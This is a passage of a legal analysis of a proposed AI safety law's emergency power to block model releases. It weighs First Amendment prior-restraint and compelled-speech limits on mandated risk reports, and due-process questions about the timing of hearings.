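*Freedman* may well not apply. In 2002, the Court held that a Chicago rule requiring permits for large events in parks did not need those safeguards, because the rule had nothing to do with what people said there. The government would argue that a model's ability to cause a catastrophe is just as unrelated to its ideas. It could also cite the Court's 2025 TikTok decision, which upheld a law that could force the app off the American market. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and gave weight to the government's judgment about national security.

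Anthropic's option of suing first comes much closer to meeting *Freedman* than section 8 does. A law could use that procedure only for publishing weights, where the free speech claim is strongest, and let the Secretary act first against hosted models. But a few days' delay in blocking a release also matters most for weights. A provisional order lasting a week or two, with the Secretary required to sue before it expires, would be a reasonable compromise, because a court could rule before the public had lost much and before anyone had copied the files.

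The broad reading of "imminent" adds to the constitutional risk. An order based on a possible epidemic next year would be hard to reconcile with Stewart's word "immediate." The power that lets officials act earliest may therefore be the one a court is most likely to strike down.

### Risk reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own products, a standard from a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. A test score, a sample size or the date of an incident should qualify.

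It is less certain that a government can require companies to give opinions. In 2024, the appeals court for the western states upheld an injunction against the part of a California law on children's online safety that required companies to report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The judges held that this made companies give opinions on potential harm and pushed them to restrict lawful content. Weeks later, the same court ruled that California probably could not make social networks report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

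A risk report also contains opinions about harm, so a developer could object to a duty to explain why benefits outweigh risks, or to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion. The government could reasonably reply that a report on whether a model can help build a weapon puts no pressure on anyone to remove lawful opinions. It could also point to securities law, which has long required companies to describe the risks they face. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a duty to report catastrophic AI risk.

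Legislators can reduce this risk by how they write the requirement. Requiring a table of test results is safer than requiring an essay, and a confidential report to an agency is probably easier to defend than one the company must publish under its own name. A clause stating that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one part would preserve the emergency power even if a challenge to the reports succeeded.

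### Acting first and holding the hearing later

Even if a model is not speech, the Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away someone's property or business. That usually means notice and a hearing in advance, but the Supreme Court has long allowed exceptions for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a federal law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered the public, because the operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards.

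Section 8 follows that pattern, so a complaint that the Secretary acted without a prior hearing would probably fail in a real emergency. A complaint about delay would have a better chance. The mining law required officials to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, while Section 8 gives the Secretary 14 days to answer an application to lift the order and 30 days to decide after a hearing request. Many models are on sale for only 10 to 15 months, so a developer could lose a noticeable part of a model's time on sale before anyone ruled on whether the order was justified.
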